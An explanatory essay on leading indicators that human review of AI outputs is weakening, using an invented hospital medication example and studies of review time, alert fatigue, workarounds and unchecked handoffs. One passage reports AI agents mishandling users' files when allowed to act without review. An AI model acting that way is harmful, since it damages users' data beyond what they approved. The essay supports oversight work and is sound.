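# Leading indicators of eroding safety margins in operations that rely on AI

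## Safety margins, drift and what counts as a leading indicator

A leading indicator of safety is a measure meant to show rising risk before an accident. Chemical plants, airlines and hospitals have looked for such measures for decades, because an operation can lose much of its protection against accidents while nothing visibly goes wrong. Organisations that rely on AI have the same problem. People check some of the drafts, recommendations or actions an AI system produces, but as long as the results look fine, nobody has much reason to ask how good the checking still is.

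Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft medication orders, and a small team of pharmacists reviews each draft before it goes to the ward. A control is anything the hospital relies on to prevent or catch a dangerous error. The pharmacists' review is one control, and the nurse's check of the label before giving the drug is another. In this example, which uses invented figures, the AI drafts 1,000 orders a week and two of them contain a dangerous error, such as a tenfold overdose. The pharmacists' catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they detect, is 95%, and the nurses catch 90% of the errors that the pharmacists miss. A dangerous order then reaches a patient about once in 100 weeks.

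If the pharmacists get busier and more used to seeing good drafts, and their catch rate falls to 80%, a dangerous order reaches a patient about once in 25 weeks. The risk is now four times as high, yet the hospital still has roughly a 60% chance of going three months without one. Counting the errors the pharmacists catch barely helps, because that number falls only from 1.9 to 1.6 a week, and ordinary weekly variation would hide the difference.

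The hospital has lost safety margin, which is how much worse conditions can get (more AI errors, more workload, less attention) before the controls stop preventing harm. At the old catch rate, the AI could have made four times as many dangerous errors before patients faced the risk they face now. No single decision used up that margin. A pharmacist who had approved 500 good drafts for a routine antibiotic skimmed the next one, and a manager who saw few rejections gave the team a second ward to cover. Drift is the gradual movement of an organisation's practice towards an accident, in steps that each seem reasonable.

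Software review shows a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Because the study counts approvals and comments rather than missed bugs, it is good evidence that scrutiny declined but weaker evidence that more errors got through.

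### Pressure towards a boundary nobody can see

The best-known explanation of drift comes from Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). It describes an organisation's way of working as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, a workload staff will not accept, and loss of control of the hazard, which can lead to an accident. Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Together, these pressures push work towards the limit where accidents happen. Meanwhile, people keep trying small variations in how they work and discover which ones save effort. Safety campaigns push the other way, but Rasmussen thought they work only for as long as someone keeps up the pressure.

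People fail to notice the movement because hazardous operations usually have several defences, so a lapse in one has no immediate visible effect. A pharmacist who skims gets no bad news because the nurse catches the error, and a nurse who trusts the pharmacist's signature gets none either. How far each can safely relax depends on what the other is doing, and neither can see that. (The invented figures above understate this risk because they hold the nurses' catch rate steady while the pharmacists slip.) Rasmussen's own example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to choices made in separate places, including equipment added by a shipyard, routine overloading by truck companies, time pressure from operations managers and a changed docking procedure. Each decision-maker was saving costs locally, and none could see the whole system. He argued that if the particular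 slip that sets off an accident like this were removed, another would very likely set it off later.

Rasmussen based this model largely on inquiries into disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Organisations that drifted for years and then corrected themselves do not get inquiries, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often drift ends in an accident. The model explains why margins shrink, but its boundaries have no units, so finding out how much margin is left requires separate measurements.

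In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the model to hospitals and added another line inside the true boundary, marking what staff treat as the limit of acceptable practice. Only an accident shows unambiguously where the true boundary lies. The accepted line moves inwards after a painful and public accident, but creeps outwards during long quiet periods as people cross it without consequence and crossing it becomes normal. In one of their cases, starting operations before an intensive care bed was available had become routine, and a surgical team had to cancel an operation after anaesthetising the patient because no bed had come free.

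Cook and Rasmussen also expected new information technology to lose some of its safety benefit, because the technology moves the true boundary outwards and accepted practice follows it. In the medication example, the hospital might buy a more accurate AI, cut the review team because the drafts are so good, and end up with no more margin than before.

Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to identify the boundaries of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near them. He treated safety as a control problem, like steering, and wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

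### What a clean record is worth

The accident record is the easiest measure to collect, but a poor one. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting zero complications that if an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This limit is the probability *p* at which *n* clean cases in a row would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For the medication team, three clean weeks, or 3,000 orders, are compatible with a true rate of one harmed patient a week.

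*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI drafts. Anyone who claims that a kind of task needs no review should have about 3/*q* clean audits, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review would be acceptable. In the paper's own data, 140 clean briefs support only an upper bound of 2.1% on the error rate. Even that bound is optimistic, because the briefs came from only 20 packets of material and so were not fully independent. A hospital prepared to tolerate one dangerous order in 100,000 would need 300,000 clean orders, which is almost six years of the example team's work. The rule also assumes that the risk stayed constant while the cases accumulated, which is not true under drift.

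A record of no harm also doesn't show how much safety margin an operation has. One hospital may have a year without harm because its AI made very few dangerous errors, and another because its pharmacists caught dozens. Their records would look identical, but if both hospitals switched to a worse AI model, only the second would have evidence that its pharmacists can catch dangerous errors.

### Leading, lagging, and three things to count

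Safety specialists therefore want measures that change earlier. They call these leading indicators, to distinguish them from lagging indicators, which count harm or failures after they happen. The terms come from economics, where a leading indicator is supposed to change before the economy does, and they have caused a surprising amount of trouble in safety.

Two documents shaped the modern use of "leading indicator". The Baker report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined BP's safety management after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. Former US Secretary of State James Baker led the panel. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, published *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) as a guide for chemical plants. The guide starts from the observation that most controls deteriorate over time, and that senior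 managers are often surprised to learn this from a major incident. It recommends one leading and one lagging indicator for each important control.

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) found that neither document uses the terms consistently. The Baker panel at one point treats lagging indicators as measures of harm, then gives leaks and failed alarms as examples, though these may harm nobody. The panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, but Hopkins argued that the real fault was tracking the wrong hazard. BP counted everyday injuries to workers, which are mostly unrelated to the risk of a refinery explosion. The most important new measure the panel recommended, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, was itself a lagging indicator.

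Hopkins clarified the HSE guide by separating three types of measure. Type A records whether people carry out safety checks on schedule, type B records the failures those checks uncover, and type C records failures that come to light in use, when something unexpected happens. The table gives an example of each type from the medication team and shows its label under each of the three approaches Hopkins found in the guide.

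| What is counted | Medication team example | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | HSE's input/outcome distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Checks done on schedule | Share of planned weekly re-reads of approved orders that a second pharmacist completes on time | No label | Leading | Leading |
| B. Failures found by checks | Share of re-read orders in which the second pharmacist finds a missed error | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
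| C. Failures revealed in use | Number of approved orders that a nurse stops at the bedside because the dose is wrong | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Type B is hard to classify. An error found in a re-read has harmed nobody, so it seems like an early warning, but it also shows that the review has already failed once. Type A has a different weakness because it measures activity rather than the quality of review. A team can complete every re-read on time and find errors in a third of them, or fall weeks behind on re-reads while its everyday reviewing is excellent.

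Hopkins left the definitions alone and argued that a measure should show how well the controls are working. Its usefulness depends on whether the events it counts happen often enough, over the period in question, to form a rate. If they do, even deaths are a good indicator. He gave the example of Chinese coal mines, where by his figure well over 10,000 miners were dying each year. If the mines doubled their safety audits and the death rate did not change, nobody should conclude that safety had improved. Where harm is rare, the organisation has to count something that happens earlier and more often, but Hopkins advised going back only as far as necessary. The first events to consider are failures of controls in use, because each one means that a potential accident has already got through part of the defences.

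Which indicators are useful depends on scale, which Hopkins called a zoom effect. In the running example, a dangerous order reaches a patient once in 100 weeks at one hospital, too rarely for the hospital to detect a change. A chain of 200 such hospitals would see about two a week, and a rise to eight a week would be obvious within a month. The single hospital has to count events further upstream, but even those may be too rare to reveal a change quickly. If the pharmacists' catch rate fell from 95% to 80%, bedside catches by nurses would rise from about one every eleven weeks to one every three, and the hospital might need most of a year to be sure of the change. A better AI would make fewer natural errors to count, so the change would be even harder to detect.

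Some warnings are single events that will not show up in a chart of rates. Before the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, the plant had an unusual cold-temperature incident that, according to Hopkins, managers should have treated as a warning but did not. The medication team's equivalent might be a night when the AI drafts a sensible order under the wrong patient's name. Even if that happens only once, someone still has to report it and find out why.

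Replies to Hopkins's paper filled a special issue of the journal *Safety Science* but settled little. In *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, Mazri (2024) counts three incompatible meanings still in use: some people draw the line between leading and lagging at a particular control, others draw it at the accident itself, and others call a measure leading if it anticipates any change in the organisation's vulnerability. *Unravelling the Gordian knot of leading indicators* (Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), a review of 468 publications, found that even a near miss can be either leading or lagging. A worker's slip, for example, is a lagging indicator of poor housekeeping and a leading indicator of a worse fall. It seems safest to treat "leading" as a claim that a measure moves before harm does, and to ask for evidence of its predictive validity, meaning how well it forecasts the outcome it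 is supposed to warn of.

### Candidates for work that relies on AI

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose several ways to monitor the people who oversee AI agents, and older safety research suggests others. The main candidates are these:

- Review time is the time a person spends examining one AI output before deciding on it, and a fall while approvals hold steady may mean that attention is fading.
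- The override rate is the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects, changes or reverses, while the acceptance rate is the share that pass unchanged.
- Evidence-seeking is how often reviewers ask for more information, especially when the stakes rise.
- Workarounds are ways of getting work done that bypass a procedure or control, such as approving a whole shift's orders in one click.
- Unverified handoffs occur when an AI output passes to the next person, system or AI agent with no check in between.
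- Assumption checks test whether the conditions that made the arrangement safe, for instance a limit on orders per pharmacist per hour, still hold.
- Planted errors are known mistakes that someone puts among real outputs to test whether reviewers notice them, which gets round the shortage of natural errors.

Watching any of these indicators is useful only if protection weakens some time before anyone is hurt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this can happen when AI agents produce more than people can review, and scrutiny becomes superficial long before a failure gets through. Advocates of these measures disagree about whether the weakening shows first in how people handle outputs, in departures from procedure, in broken assumptions or in missed planted errors. Sceptics doubt that any of the measures predicts accidents well enough to act on. Even a clear change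 in a measure can have more than one explanation. A hospital's override rate would fall if its pharmacists stopped reading the AI's outputs, but also if the AI improved. A measure may also become less informative once managers act on it. Mitchell and colleagues concede this risk for their own proposals, and Hopkins raised it about tying safety indicators to pay.

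## Watching how people handle AI outputs

The main reason to look first at how people handle outputs is that there is plenty of data. The software in which the pharmacists approve the AI's drafts already records when someone opened a draft, how long it stayed on screen and whether anything changed before approval. Dangerous errors are rare, but the medication team completes 1,000 reviews a week. Suppose those reviews average 72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 60. The weekly average is then accurate to within about four seconds, so a ten-second fall would be noticeable in the week it happened, long before any change in the number of errors nurses catch at the bedside became clear.

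The logs cover every decision, including those on a night shift that no auditor samples. They should also show a problem early, because a pharmacist who stops reading drafts properly spends less time on them from the first day. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call analysing logs like this systemic oversight, in which someone studies aggregate data over days or weeks and then changes the AI, the task or the staffing. A real-time overseer instead corrects one output at a time.

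### The precedent in aviation

Airlines have analyzed records of ordinary operations for decades. In flight data monitoring, an airline downloads a plane's recorded data after every flight, not only after a crash, and searches it for small departures from normal flying. In the method Walker describes in *Redefining the Incidents to Learn From*, the airline uses its routine flights to establish what is normal. Software then scans for a standard list of events, such as a fast approach or a heavy landing, and compares the results with the spread over the previous six months. A result one standard deviation outside the expected range gets an amber flag and is investigated further. A result three standard deviations outside gets a red flag and must be investigated immediately.

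An airline with just over 200 aircraft gets about 7,000 red flags a month this way, roughly one per aircraft per day. Passengers would notice hardly any of the events behind them. Analysts therefore must work out what a flag means before anyone acts on it. One airline found that fast touchdowns and runway excursions had both risen in January, and traced the rise to unusually high winds. Another trained its crews to stop landing too far down the runway. Landings moved back to the right place, but crews also began abandoning far more landings at low height. The training had moved some of the risk elsewhere, which the airline noticed only because it kept watching the other measures.

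A hospital could copy most of this, including the baseline, the graded flags and the habit of investigating before reacting. But while engineers can calculate how much runway a plane needs if it lands too fast, nobody can calculate how many more overdoses a hospital will miss if reviews get a few seconds shorter. Walker concedes that even in established industries the link between leading indicators and outcomes is "far from formally tested in many cases".

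### Why people check less

Mitchell and colleagues start their explanation with an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a system does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. Monotony makes this worse. In the medication example, a pharmacist reads about 500 drafts for each dangerous one, so a careful check nearly always ends in the same approval as a careless one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes one regular AI user as saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

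That may be a sensible way to save effort when errors do little harm, but a reviewer who overrates the AI will take it too far. In an example from *Counting the Bandages*, excessive trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors that got through led to 135 minutes of later work. Workload can produce the same behaviour even without trust in the AI. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests and skipping review when they were short of time.

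The most detailed figures on these causes come from an older kind of software. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to alerts in their patient records system between 2010 and 2013. The data included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 330,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The study aimed to distinguish between two explanations of why clinicians ignore alerts. They might have too much to process and miss what matters, or they might get used to an alert and respond less the longer they receive it.

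Overload explained the data better than a gradual loss of attention. Clinicians who received one more reminder per patient visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Each five-point rise in the percentage of repeats, meaning the same reminder for the same patient in the same year, was associated with a 10% drop in acceptance. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over time. The exception was a flu vaccination reminder, but many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. In an earlier trial cited by Ancker and colleagues, responses to alerts about clinical trial recruitment did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A hospital should therefore track how many outputs each case generates and how many are repeats, and should not assume that attention declines on a fixed schedule.

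Ancker and colleagues could not tell which dismissals were mistakes, and many dismissals of alerts are correct. Their findings also need some adapting for AI drafts, because a tired clinician dismisses an alert with one click, while the easiest response for a tired pharmacist reviewing a draft is to approve it. In both settings, the sign of fatigue would be a growing share of whichever response takes the least effort.

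### Four signals in the logs

Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for a fall in review time while approval rates stay constant. Reviews might get shorter for the harmless reason that the AI has improved and the pharmacists have fewer drafts to correct, but approval rates would then rise too. A constant approval rate makes that explanation much weaker. Practice could still explain the faster reviews, since people get quicker at any repeated task.

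A related warning sign is review time that does not increase with complexity. An order for a patient with failing kidneys who takes twelve other drugs should take longer to check than an order for paracetamol. This comparison is less affected by differences in skill, because an expert may be quick at everything and still slow down for hard cases. If a pharmacist used to spend four times as long on complex orders as on routine ones, and now spends nearly the same on both, her review time probably no longer depends on what the order contains.

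Reviewers may also disagree with the AI less often as time passes or as its work gets more complex. In *Habituation at the Gate*, code reviewers approved more as they gained experience, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could also cause this fall, so this is the most ambiguous of the signals.

The remaining signal is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues reason that "a reviewer who stops asking questions has likely stopped reviewing". They present this as a new idea, so it has less research behind it than the other signals. The nearest field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which followed code review at one company as automated review took over more of the work. The share of proposed changes with a human-written review comment fell from about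 39% to 21%. The share that a person approved without comment stayed near 50%, so a manager who tracked only that figure would have seen no change. But silent approvals rose from about 56% to 70% of all human reviews.

### Measuring review time

The time between an AI output's arrival and its approval is a misleading measure of how carefully people review it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the time before a decision rose while scrutiny declined, possibly because changes waited longer in a queue. A hospital that timed orders this way could wrongly conclude that its overloaded pharmacists were taking more care. Timing should start when the pharmacist opens the draft and stop when she switches to unrelated work or locks the screen, so that interruptions such as phone calls don't count as review.

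Removing idle time can also remove review time, however. When Dissanayake and colleagues recorded people checking an AI agent's code, those who found and fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, against 43% for those who missed it. Some of that time was probably spent reading and thinking. Excluding every second without a keystroke would discard much of the review, especially for pharmacists, who type very little. Capping unusually long gaps is safer, and time spent looking at the patient's lab results should count as review.

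Averages can also mislead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports medians because a few very busy reviewers distorted the means. But the median stays the same if a reviewer checks most drafts properly and approves the rest without a proper check, so the hospital should also track the lower tail, such as the time below which the fastest tenth of reviews fall. The invented figures below show why it should do this separately for routine and complex orders.

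| Type of order | Median at baseline | Median now | Fastest tenth at baseline | Fastest tenth now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 45 seconds | 36 seconds | under 20 seconds | under 16 seconds |
| Complex | 180 seconds | 174 seconds | under 90 seconds | under 12 seconds |

Reviews of routine orders have sped up evenly, which may be due to practice. For complex orders, the median review time has barely changed, but one in ten now gets less than 12 seconds, and someone should find out which orders those are and who approved them. Combining the two types would obscure this difference and could also raise a false alarm. If routine orders take 40 seconds and complex ones 160, and routine orders rise from half of all orders to four-fifths, the average falls from 100 seconds to 64 even though every order gets the same care. The hospital should sort orders by facts in the patient's record, such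 as kidney function and number of drugs, because sorting them by review time would hide the change it is looking for.

Each reviewer also needs a personal baseline. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how thoroughly they had checked each piece of work. Across one person's tasks, higher ratings went with more time and more tests, but differences in ratings between people did not. The baseline should also stay fixed, because a moving one falls along with a slow decline. This makes the airlines' six-month window a poor model. If review time falls by 1% a week, after a year it is 41% below where it started, but only about 13% below the average of the previous six months. The hospital would do better to use figures from a period when it had independent evidence of a good catch rate, and to reset them only when the AI or the task changes.

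### How much time each output can get

Dividing the total hours reviewers have for reviewing by the number of outputs gives the most time they can spend on an average output. This is a useful figure that requires no record of anyone's behaviour. If two pharmacists each have ten hours a week and must review 1,000 orders between them, they can spend at most 72 seconds on an average order.

Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on the orders. Suppose 800 are routine and need 45 seconds each, while 200 are complex and need three minutes. Each group takes 36,000 seconds, so the work fills all the available time and leaves none for interruptions or busier days. If the manager then gives the same pharmacists a second ward with the same number and mix of orders, the limit drops to 36 seconds. If they keep spending three minutes on every complex order, the 400 complex orders use up the whole week and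 the 1,600 routine ones get no review.

The manager can do this sum before adding the ward, so it gives an earlier warning than anything in the logs. The amount of review each output needs is the difficult input, and the AI's accuracy is a poor guide to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A hospital could therefore switch to a similarly accurate AI and need about a third more review time.

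This calculation is most useful for showing that a promised review cannot be taking place. Passing the capacity test is little evidence of careful review, because a pharmacist with two minutes for an order may spend ten seconds on it. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload on responses to alerts, but they measured workload as patients and visits per year and had no data on time pressure during a visit. A part-time clinician with few patients a year may still be rushed during a visit, so their finding does not make the calculation pointless.

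### Seconds per claim at Cigna

The US health insurer Cigna is an extreme case from before the current generation of AI. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Working 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim, so staffing and volume alone were enough to rule out a proper reading.

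Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so they affected payment and did not deny anyone care. Two members of its health plans later sued in California, The Hospitalist reported, alleging that Cigna had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

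Cigna chose this process deliberately rather than drifting into it. A former executive who helped develop the system told ProPublica that having doctors review every rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. The case is still useful for understanding review time as an indicator, because Cigna already sent medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. A safety manager could have read the same figures as a warning, but such data offers no protection unless someone is responsible for asking whether the work is possible at that speed. Complaints would have been a poor substitute, since Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal.

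### Fast experts and busy reviewers

Few would dispute that 1.2 seconds is too short to review a claim, but most logs will be harder to interpret. An experienced pharmacist can recognise a standard dose at a glance, and after a few thousand drafts in the same layout she knows where to look. A quick response can also be a reasonable reaction to a badly designed system. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

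The opposite problem, in which reviewers are visibly busy but check the wrong things, may be more serious for this approach. The best test so far is a laboratory experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that people can be confident while missing defects. Each of 36 people with at least basic programming skills used an AI agent to complete six short coding tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, wrong and visibly failing the automatic checks in two, and wrong but passing the checks in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

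Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 they did at least one check beyond the automatic ones, but many of those checks could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not expose that defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

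Everyone did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. The table shows the results for the tasks with hidden defects in both rounds.

| Share of tasks with a hidden defect | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant did an extra check | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| The check addressed a risk in the task's requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
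| Participant recognised the defect from that evidence | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Participant fixed the defect, by any route | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Detection nearly doubled between the rounds, but the share of tasks with an extra check did not change, so a manager who counted checks would have missed the improvement. Confidence was no better a guide, because participants rated theirs four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Eye tracking and heart-rate data did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones either.

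Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. That gap probably overstates how useful review time is as an indicator, because both figures cover the whole task and people who found a defect then had to fix it. Some of the time without typing may also have been spent waiting for the agent to rewrite its code. To forecast missed errors, a hospital would need to know how long people looked before they noticed anything, which the totals do not show. The defects also varied in difficulty, with detection rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so even a long review can miss an error that is hard to find.

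Attention may also change too quickly for a weekly chart to show. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the result fits the idea that one good output can be enough for people to relax.

These were short exercises with nothing at stake, and pharmacists checking real orders may behave differently. Even so, the results suggest that a very short review is good evidence that nobody read the output, but spending longer on it is only weak evidence of a careful check. The hospital would learn more by logging whether the pharmacist opened the information that could expose a particular error, such as the kidney results for a drug the kidneys clear, than by counting clicks or minutes.

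Review logs also omit actions that nobody reviewed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session, so there was no review time to measure.

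## Counting workarounds and unchecked handoffs

To find out what bypasses review, the hospital has to compare how it planned the work with how staff do it. Resilience engineering, a school of safety research that psychologist Erik Hollnagel and engineer David Woods helped found in the 2000s, treats the gap between the two as one of the main things to watch. But its researchers do not assume that the gap is bad, which makes it awkward to count.

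### Why staff depart from the plan

Hollnagel distinguishes work-as-imagined from work-as-done. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that designers and managers imagine the work from a distance, while pilots and maintenance technicians do it. The hospital's procedure may assume two pharmacists at their screens and complete lab results for every patient. But on a given day, one pharmacist might be in a meeting while the lab is running late and a ward is phoning about a patient in pain. Someone then has to decide which orders can wait, without guidance from the procedure.

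Richard Cook, the doctor who wrote *Going solid* with Rasmussen, thought this was normal. His *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that complex systems always run with some parts broken and keep going because people make them work. For example, staff move scarce expertise to where they expect trouble, or keep open a way to retreat if something fails. On this view, a pharmacist who lets routine antibiotics wait so that she can read the chemotherapy orders properly is breaking a first-come, first-served rule and making patients safer.

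Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, defined safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, whereas most definitions refer to avoiding harm. He also noted that things go right many orders of magnitude more often than they go wrong, so an organisation that studies only its failures ignores most of what it could learn from.

Adapting takes spare time, people or equipment, and Woods has urged organisations to watch how much of these they have left. The two pharmacists in the running example have no spare time, because a normal week's orders already fill their review hours. If one is ill, the other can cover only half the work. A manager could track this by recording how many hours a week the queue exceeds what the people on shift can read, and how long it takes to clear after a surge. A rise in either figure would be a warning even if every order had so far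 received a proper review.

Cook added that staff stay within safe limits only if they can tell where performance starts to deteriorate, and that they learn this from experience with failure. A pharmacist who sees two dangerous drafts in every thousand gets little of that experience.

### One click with three explanations

Suppose the pharmacists used to make ten batch approvals a week, each covering many orders with one click, and now make 40. They may have stopped reading the orders, in which case they are bypassing the control. Or the software may be badly designed. If it splits a ten-day course of treatment into 30 drafts, one for each dose, a pharmacist who has read the first has little reason to open the other 29. Or the hospital may have had a surge of patients, and a pharmacist may have approved 200 harmless saline flushes together to leave time for the insulin orders. That would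 be skilled work, but it would also show that the team was short of capacity.

The three cases produce the same count but need different responses. Reminding staff of the rules would not stop software from producing 30 copies of an order, and banning batch approval would leave the pharmacist in the surge with less time for insulin orders.

A low count isn't very reassuring either. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a study of nurses at four Dutch hospitals, defines workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal procedures or workflow". A shortcut that everyone takes every day is no longer temporary, and staff may not think of it as a shortcut. In *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier studies, even the reviewers sometimes could not tell whether a behaviour was a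 workaround until they knew the reason for it. They counted a skipped wristband check as one when the suggested obstacle was the time the check took.

Hindsight makes workarounds look more informative than they are. Investigators nearly always find workarounds after an accident, but they would probably also find plenty in a hospital that had not had an accident. This is one reason sceptics distrust drift as an explanation for accidents.

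### Bar codes at five hospitals

The best-known study of workarounds in hospitals, *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), examined bar-code medication systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. These systems are a control rather like the pharmacists' review. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging before giving the drug, and a computer raises an alert if they do not match the order. The researchers watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, attended meetings, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how the process could fail, and reviewed a month of override logs from four of the hospitals.

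Koppel and colleagues found 15 types of workaround. Nurses skipped steps, did them in the wrong order or added unauthorised ones. Some scanned spare copies of patients' wristband codes, which they kept on door frames or on their own belts. Others scanned one packet several times when a dose needed several packets, assuming the contents were all the same. The study also identified 31 probable causes, including flat batteries, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, and computer carts too big to fit into the room. Some bar codes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

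Nurses overrode the drug scan for 10.3% of medications, recording them as given without a confirming scan, and overrode the wristband scan for 4.2% of patients. Those rates are high for a safety control, but the scans were still useful. Over a later year at the same four hospitals, nearly four in every 1,000 scans produced an alert that apparently led a nurse to change the drug or the patient.

Koppel and colleagues list override logs as a source for three of the 15 types of workaround, so somebody who had only the logs would have missed most of them. When a nurse scans a copied wristband on a door frame, the record shows full compliance even if she then gives the drug to the wrong patient. Nurses gave no reason beyond an unspecified scanning failure for 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides. Their reasons for the 6,035 wristband overrides were more informative, because 3,631 involved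 a missing or unreadable wristband and 1,334 an equipment failure. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines.

Koppel and colleagues judged that a workaround may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, citing a nurse who gives an urgent drug without stopping to scan it. Their study did not measure harm, so its override rates cannot be used to count dangerous workarounds. They also acknowledged that they would have missed any workaround that a hospital had come to regard as best practice. The nurses knew they were being watched, which probably made them more careful than usual. The Dutch researchers tried to avoid this problem through disguised observation, in which staff do not know what the observer is really looking for.

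*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review, found that interruptions and a poor fit with clinical workflow still easily undermine these systems, even though they have had time to mature. Koppel and colleagues advised making the procedure easier to follow than to avoid. A count of workarounds alone is therefore of little use to the medication team. Someone should sit with the pharmacists from time to time and note, for each workaround, which check it removed, why they used it and what they did instead. The team could then look for a repair when a growing number of workarounds share a cause, and would have reason for alarm if a growing number left nothing in place of the missing check.

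### Tracing outputs from creation to use

An unchecked handoff is easier to interpret than a workaround. Staff may have had a good reason to skip the check, but the output still went forward without it.

To count these handoffs consistently, an auditor needs a rule for what qualifies as a check. A sensible rule is that the checker, whether a person or a system, had information that could expose an error, compared the output with it, and could have stopped the output. Approving an unopened draft would not qualify, and neither would asking the same AI agent whether it was sure. The auditor also has to choose a consequential step, after which an error can do damage or becomes hard to reverse. The medication team might choose the release of an order to the ward, and the nurse's check would then be a further defence outside the audit.

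The auditor then takes a random sample of orders that reached that step, traces each one back to its creation and marks every check along the way. Sampling from the drafts instead would include outputs that nobody relied on. For example, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* counted 17,780 recordings that clinicians started with an AI note-taker in one network of emergency departments, but only 13,400 led to a signed note.

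Suppose the hospital now uses two AI agents. The first summarises the patient's record, including weight, allergies and kidney function. The second uses the summary to draft an order, which a pharmacist reviews before its release. Each order therefore involves two handoffs, one from the first agent to the second and one from the second agent to the ward, with the pharmacist in between. For some patients, a software rule compares the summary with the record and blocks it if they disagree. An auditor traces 200 released orders and gets these (invented) results:

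| | Pharmacist checked the draft | Pharmacist did not check it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checked the summary | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| No check on the summary | 124 | 26 | 150 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

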